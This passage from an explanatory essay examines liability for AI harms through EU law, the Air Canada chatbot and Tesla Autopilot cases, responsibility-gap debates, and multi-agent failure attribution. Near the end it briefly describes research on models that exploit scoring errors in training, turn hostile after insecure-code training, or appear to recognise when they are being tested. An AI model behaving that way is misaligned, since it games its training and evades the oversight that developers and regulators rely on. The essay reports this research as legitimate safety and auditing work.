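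The log also shows that the app warned her that the dose was unusually high and that she dismissed the warning. The Directive lets a court reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. If the judge values her lost earnings at €7,000 and her pain and suffering at €5,000, then deducts a quarter for the ignored warning, she receives €9,000. The judge can decide all this from the complaints and the log, without an explanation of the dose.

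The result depends on what evidence the manufacturer happened to have, because a court can order it to disclose only evidence at its disposal. If the manufacturer had kept no count of complaints, the patient would have struggled to show that a defect was likely, and the court couldn't have penalised the manufacturer for withholding a count that didn't exist.

### Which countries have changed their laws

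A directive mostly takes effect through national laws, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass. At least four of the 27 had done so by early December. Hungary was first, in December 2025, followed by Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and Nicolas calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

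Other countries were running late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The Netherlands and Slovakia were further along and expected to pass their laws in the autumn.

The delay matters to injured people because a private person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a company. If the patient lived in a country that had missed the deadline, she would have to rely on its existing law. Judges there would have to interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allowed, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline.

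National laws may also differ, even though the Directive generally forbids member states to set stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding versions of the "excessive difficulties" test. That could make it easier to sue over opaque systems in Finland than in Germany, unless the courts decide that the drafts loosen the test more than the Directive allows.

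### Duties to keep logs and explain decisions

None of this helps the woman whose bank refused her a loan, because the Directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, including some discrimination claims, but withdrew it in 2025. She therefore depends more on laws that require companies to keep records and explain their decisions.

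The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, reserves many of its duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including most systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, must build it to log events automatically throughout its life. Both providers and deployers, the organisations that use the system, must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

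An injured person has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so a company that keeps logs for only six months could lawfully delete them before anyone asks for them, unless another law requires it to keep them longer. But if a system lacks a logging function that the law requires, it may break a mandatory safety rule, which would allow a court to presume a defect.

The AI Act also limits how far companies can pass responsibility along the supply chain. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A bank that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a credit scorer would become the scorer's provider. Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system generally have to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access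 it needs.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is much less than a full explanation of the model. The right applies only where no other EU law already grants it.

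The EU postponed many of these duties in 2026. The rules on logging and roles will apply to credit scoring and similar uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

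An older law gives the applicant a similar right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. She asked how the check had reached that rating, and the dispute over how much Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her came before the Court.

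The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be. The judges linked this requirement to her right to contest the decision, which she can't use effectively unless she understands the decision.

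The bank could probably meet this standard by telling its applicant that she would have received the loan without the missed payment, whether it used its points formula or a neural network. A full explanation of the network would probably not satisfy the Court, even if someone could produce one, because the applicant couldn't understand it. The bank might still be able to pick, from several accurate explanations, the one least likely to make her complain.

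Companies can't withhold information simply by calling their methods trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National laws can't set a blanket rule in favour of secrecy.

The GDPR right may not require the bank to explain the score if a loan officer reviews it and really makes the decision herself, because the decision is then no longer fully automated. Article 86 would help in that case, since it also covers decisions in which a person relies on a system's output.

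### Air Canada's chatbot

Two North American cases show how courts can assign responsibility without these special rules. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The policy on the airline's own bereavement travel page did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the application.

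In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's misleading statement as negligent misrepresentation, a form of fault liability. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that Air Canada made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A screenshot of the chat proved what the chatbot had written, and the airline's web page proved that it was wrong.

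Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an idea that resembles the "shell company" Bryson warned about. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada never told him whether the chatbot used a neural network or a list of prepared answers, and he didn't need to know that to decide who was liable.

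Air Canada also failed to provide evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the figure of about $380 per flight that an employee had given Moffatt by phone. Courts have long been able to draw such adverse inferences, and the Product Liability Directive's presumption against companies that withhold evidence works in a similar way. With taxes and charges, Moffatt should have paid 979.48 Canadian dollars instead of 1,630.36. Moffatt received the difference of 650.88, plus interest and fees.

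The weakest part of the decision is the finding of negligence. A careful company's chatbot can still make a mistake, so one wrong answer doesn't prove carelessness. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he didn't discuss how it had tested the chatbot or what a careful airline would have done. In practice, this came close to strict liability. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that the decision was low-level and analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Sookman (2024) sees the decision as a small step beyond earlier cases, which concerned automated tools that followed preprogrammed rules.

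### The Autopilot verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a young couple standing beside a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

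McGee admitted that he had been distracted, and settled with the victims separately. Angulo and Benavides' family also sued Tesla, which argued that McGee alone was to blame. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom decided which of their four claims could go to a jury:

| Claim against Tesla | What the victims had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Tesla's design itself was unsafe, and this contributed to the harm | Went to the jury |
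| Failure to warn | Tesla didn't warn drivers adequately of Autopilot's risks | Went to the jury |
| Defective manufacture | This car differed from Tesla's intended design | Dismissed |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Tesla owed these victims a duty that could support a claim based on reliance | Dismissed |

The last claim is the kind that succeeded against Air Canada. The law firm WSHB explains that it failed here because Tesla owed no such duty to the victims, who were bystanders, not customers. The manufacturing claim failed because they had no evidence that this car departed from Tesla's design. People harmed by a learned model will often face the same problem, since every copy of the model is normally identical, so any fault is in the design they all share.

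The victims could support their design claim by pointing to choices Tesla had made around the software, without anyone having to explain why Autopilot failed to stop the car. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, one was letting drivers switch on Autopilot where it wasn't designed to work, including the two-lane road where the crash happened. The headings of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) show that the victims' expert also criticised the driver-monitoring system and how collision warnings and emergency braking were triggered.

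McGee's admission didn't settle the case either. Bloom noted that McGee had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she let the warning claim proceed partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. The victims also argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

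Getting the car's records was harder. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it couldn't find key data from the crash, but a hacker working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla then found a copy on its own servers and denied deliberately hiding the data. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that fails to disclose such data risks a court presuming that its product was defective.

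In August 2025, the jury gave McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then took the case to a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla and objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

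The punitive award may be the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's own share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

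The new European Union rules would divide the cost of the same crash differently. A manufacturer's liability to a victim isn't reduced when someone else, such as a distracted driver, also contributed to the harm. If a court found Autopilot defective and valued the losses at $129 million, Tesla would owe the victims the full amount. It could then try to recover part of that from the driver under national law. But Tesla would probably still pay far less than $243 million, because the Directive provides only for compensation and European courts usually award much less for pain and grief than American juries do.

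## Where assigning responsibility falls short

Under strict liability, courts often order companies to pay for accidents without deciding that anyone deserves blame. Bryson's approach does need someone to be at fault, because it aims at correction and deterrence as well as payment. But some philosophers think learning machines can cause harm that is nobody's fault.

### Harms that are nobody's fault

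Matthias (2004) gives the best-known version of this argument in *The responsibility gap*. He holds that people are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole. She had too little control to be blamed, and society bears the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, having learned which kinds of terrain are easy from the ground it has already crossed, and it falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle's choice depended on what it recorded after landing.

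Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He argues that better engineering can't close it, because a machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors, and he doesn't expect society to give such machines up. In another of his examples, a learning lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting. But Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The gap is much narrower if people can answer for the decision to sell or use a machine, even when they can't answer for each thing it does.

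Kroll objects that anyone who calls a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for its failures. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but we still punish those who fall below their profession's standard of care.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted its movements, but she is plainly to blame. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs finds that believers in the gap haven't specified what conduct in such cases would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one. He also doubts that a gap would encourage recklessness, since reckless people would remain blameworthy. He suggests that blameless people might still owe compensation.

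Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible for it. If we can't, and machines are not fit subjects for blame, then it is a mistake to demand somebody to blame. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technology.

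In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Their dispute is partly about words. If a carefully built robot injures a child, the parents may want someone to answer for it, and Tigard can tell them only that there is nobody to ask. But Königs is right about incentives, which matter most for Bryson's argument. Deterrence works as long as careless people can expect punishment, and insurance or strict liability can pay for accidents that careful people couldn't have prevented.

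### Making the machine a legal person

Some people would fill the gap by holding the machine itself responsible. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused.

Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea later that year in *Of, for, and by the people*. They accept that the law could make robots legal persons, because it already treats companies as persons and can give that status to almost anything. They object that people would use robots as liability shields. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each a legal person with €10,000 in assets, and one injures someone, causing €2 million in damages. If the victim can sue only the robot, she gets €10,000, and the company keeps its other assets.

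Governments have used a legal person in much this way. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to hold up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989, Britain's highest court decided that the creditors could not recover the money from the member states, because the council was a separate legal person. The states later agreed to pay part of the debt.

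Compulsory insurance, which the Parliament also proposed, would protect victims better. If one robot in 1,000 causes a €2 million accident each year, a fair premium is €2,000 per robot a year. But the company would pay the premiums, and the law could require the company to buy insurance without making the robot a legal person. Legal personhood would only shield the company from liability for damage above the insured amount.

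*Tragic Choices* describes an opposing view from the philosopher Christian List, who compares some AI systems to group agents such as companies. We hold a company responsible as well as its staff, so he thinks we might plausibly give some AI systems a form of moral and legal responsibility too. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* also defends the idea of blaming a machine, but notes that some writers use "responsibility" to mean deserving punishment, while others mean a duty to explain and justify one's conduct.

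List's comparison is most persuasive for a system that nobody controls any longer, such as a trading program that still holds money after the company that made it has closed. If the program had legal personality, its victims could sue it. But offering that status would also give companies a reason to build systems that nobody controls. In October 2020, the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from people building, using or interfering with them.

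### Many hands and long supply chains

Many people can contribute to a harm without any of them doing enough to deserve all the blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Königs leaves it out of his argument because it also arises without autonomous machines, but it may be the more common difficulty in practice.

When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this "problem of many hands" to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had faults, its designers had left out hardware safety locks that earlier models had, its manufacturer was overconfident, and hospital staff had got used to frequent error messages. Nissenbaum adds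 that people make it even harder to assign responsibility when they treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, or sell software while disclaiming liability for it.

The people who build and run an AI system today often work for different companies. A bank may buy data from one company and a model from another, run both on a third company's computers, and hire a fourth to adapt them. Each company can see its immediate suppliers and customers, but often not the companies beyond them. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, calls this limit the accountability horizon.

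A chain can also fail when every company in it does what it promised. Suppose six companies each promise and supply a part that works correctly in 98% of cases, any one error spoils the result, and the errors are independent. The chain then produces the right result in only 0.98⁶, or about 89%, of cases. If a refused applicant complains, each company can truthfully reply that its part performed as agreed.

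The usual solution is to make one company liable to the victim and let it recover the cost from its suppliers. Here that company would be the bank, which chose to combine the six parts and so should have calculated the 89%. This arrangement protects the applicant well because she doesn't need to identify the suppliers. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats defective parts similarly.

This approach is less effective at making the company that could have prevented the harm pay for it. Software contracts often limit a supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If a small company pays €50,000 a year for a model that causes €5 million of damage, it may recover only 1% of its loss. It usually can't negotiate better terms with a large supplier, inspect the model, or stop the supplier from changing it. The supplier then has little financial reason to improve the model, apart from protecting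 its reputation and avoiding direct claims from victims.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. This person takes the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

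One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recovered control. The pilots made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. But automation had left the pilots little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them when the speed sensors had failed. The Tempe crash followed a similar pattern, and the operator was the only person convicted.

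Supporters of Bryson's approach can answer that investigators can keep looking for fault but need better records. In both crashes, investigators identified design and training problems as well as human errors. But companies tend to record operators much more closely than managers. Uber's camera filmed the operator's face, while nothing comparable recorded the discussions that led the company to halve the crew. An investigator who follows the most detailed records will tend to find the operator's mistakes first.

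Matthias's condition of control helps here, even for people who reject his conclusion. Suppose the bank has each loan officer approve 400 of its network's decisions in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each one, so her signature is weak evidence that she made the decision herself. If a court asked what she could realistically have noticed and changed in that time, most of the responsibility would shift back to whoever set the quota.

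### Finding the faulty agent in a group

The problem of many hands can arise even within a single program. Developers now often combine several language-model agents, with one planning a task, another searching the web and a third checking the answer. The agents can't be responsible in Bryson's sense, but the people who maintain the system need to know which agent went wrong, especially if different companies supplied the agents.

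In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, and the logs from these have at most ten steps. The other system was carefully built by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

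An error counts as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several decisive errors, the earliest is the right answer. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Judging one step at a time was best for finding the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, while random guessing would have averaged nearly 12%. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost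 none of the faulty steps.

The results improved considerably in 2026. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate program to recognise faulty steps from a language model's internal activity as the model reads the log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked newer models to identify the faulty steps.

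| Method | Exact step, algorithm-built teams | Exact step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% | 8% |
| ReCast, a trained program (Jin and colleagues) | 45% | 33% |
| Best newer model for each column (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% | 39% |

The last two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the tests used different numbers of logs. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so 39% would mean 11 correct answers out of 28. The best model named the right agent more often, in 67% of cases for the algorithm-built teams and 82% for the hand-built system.

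ReCast reached 91% on another benchmark, Who&When Pro, in which researchers insert an error into each run. This score doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains cues to the right answer, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than those agents make naturally.

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because more than one agent may reasonably be held responsible for a failure. Suppose a planner asks for last year's sales figures instead of this year's, a searcher finds the figures for the wrong company, and a checker approves them. Under Who&When, the failure would be attributed to the planner, because its decisive error came first. A manager might reasonably blame the checker, whose only job was to catch such mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often allow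 several valid attributions, and finds that language models do well when a benchmark accepts more than one.

A company is responsible for its whole system, so it can answer to its customers without finding the faulty agent. It may also be able to improve the system without identifying the right agent every time. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results over many failures of the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. But a company that wants a supplier to pay for a particular failure needs to know which agent caused it, and even the best models often get this wrong.

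Looking inside a model can help find the faulty step. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models as they read the logs. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of the shorter logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the classifier had learned from labelled failures. Still, the model's internal activity contained useful information that its answers lacked.

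### The case for explanation before harm occurs

Technical understanding also matters to responsibility because negligence depends on what developers could have foreseen, as Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) point out in *Mele's Digital Zygote*. They argue that nobody can separate a network's foreseeable predictions from its unforeseeable ones, because training starts from random numbers and ends at one of a vast number of possible networks, and because the data the network receives in use keep changing. In their view, developers must therefore be responsible for all of its predictions or none. They still deny that AI creates a special responsibility gap, because they think human actions raise the same problem.

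Their standard for foreseeability is narrower than the one courts usually apply. They count an event as foreseeable if most people would consider it highly probable, whereas negligence usually concerns kinds of risk, including unlikely ones. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

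Suppose a hospital uses a network to check 10,000 biopsies, of which 1,000 contain cancer. The network finds all 1,000 but also wrongly reports cancer in 3% of the 9,000 healthy patients, or 270 people. A second test for all 1,270 positive results would cost €381,000 at €300 each. If each wrong diagnosis causes €20,000 of harm, leaving out the second test would cause €5.4 million of harm. The hospital would be negligent to skip the second test, even though nobody could predict which patients the network would misdiagnose.

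This calculation works only for kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Before Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could also make it hostile in ordinary conversation, few developers would have tested for that. Now they would find it harder to justify skipping the test. Research into how models work can therefore widen the range of harms for which a developer could be found negligent, which also gives companies a reason not to look too closely at their own models. Courts can judge a company by what a competent developer should have known, but that standard can't cover failures that no researcher has discovered.

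Even perfect rules about fault may deter too little if the possible harm is very large. Suppose a company worth €100 million has a model with a 1% chance of causing €10 billion of damage, and a €5 million safety measure would remove the risk. The measure would save society an expected €100 million. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only €1 million, less than the measure costs. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Even a company that could pay for all the damage couldn't undo any deaths.

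The law could require the company to insure itself for the full €10 billion. A fair premium would be €100 million, so the company would gladly spend €5 million on a measure that reduced it. But the insurer must be able to tell that the measure works, and it can't wait for accidents to find out. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release faces the same problem. Tests may be enough if the model behaves the same way in use, but some models appear to recognise when they are being tested. Evidence about what happens inside the model is much more valuable in those cases.

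The remaining argument for explanation is that engineers may need it to repair a faulty model. They can sometimes manage without it, as doctors did with aspirin. Doctors prescribed the drug for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. In the early 1980s, studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can kill children. Parents largely stopped giving aspirin to sick children and cases fell sharply, although nobody knew how it contributed to the illness. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that doctors can likewise use opaque models accountably, and that insisting on simpler models may reduce accuracy that patients need. But researchers discovered the danger of aspirin by counting children who were already ill, and that approach is unacceptable when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

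In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued more broadly that it is basically unacceptable for people not to understand how very powerful AI systems work, given how much the economy and national security will depend on them. He wants something like a brain scan for models that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power before release. He hoped such methods would reliably detect most problems by 2027, though Anthropic's interpretability team has since turned to more immediate safety work. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject because, as he notes, opacity keeps AI out of uses such as mortgage lending, where the law may require an explanation.

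*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. The model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the four investigating teams discovered this, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model questions and read its replies. The successful teams didn't need a full explanation of the model, but they needed access to much more than its answers.
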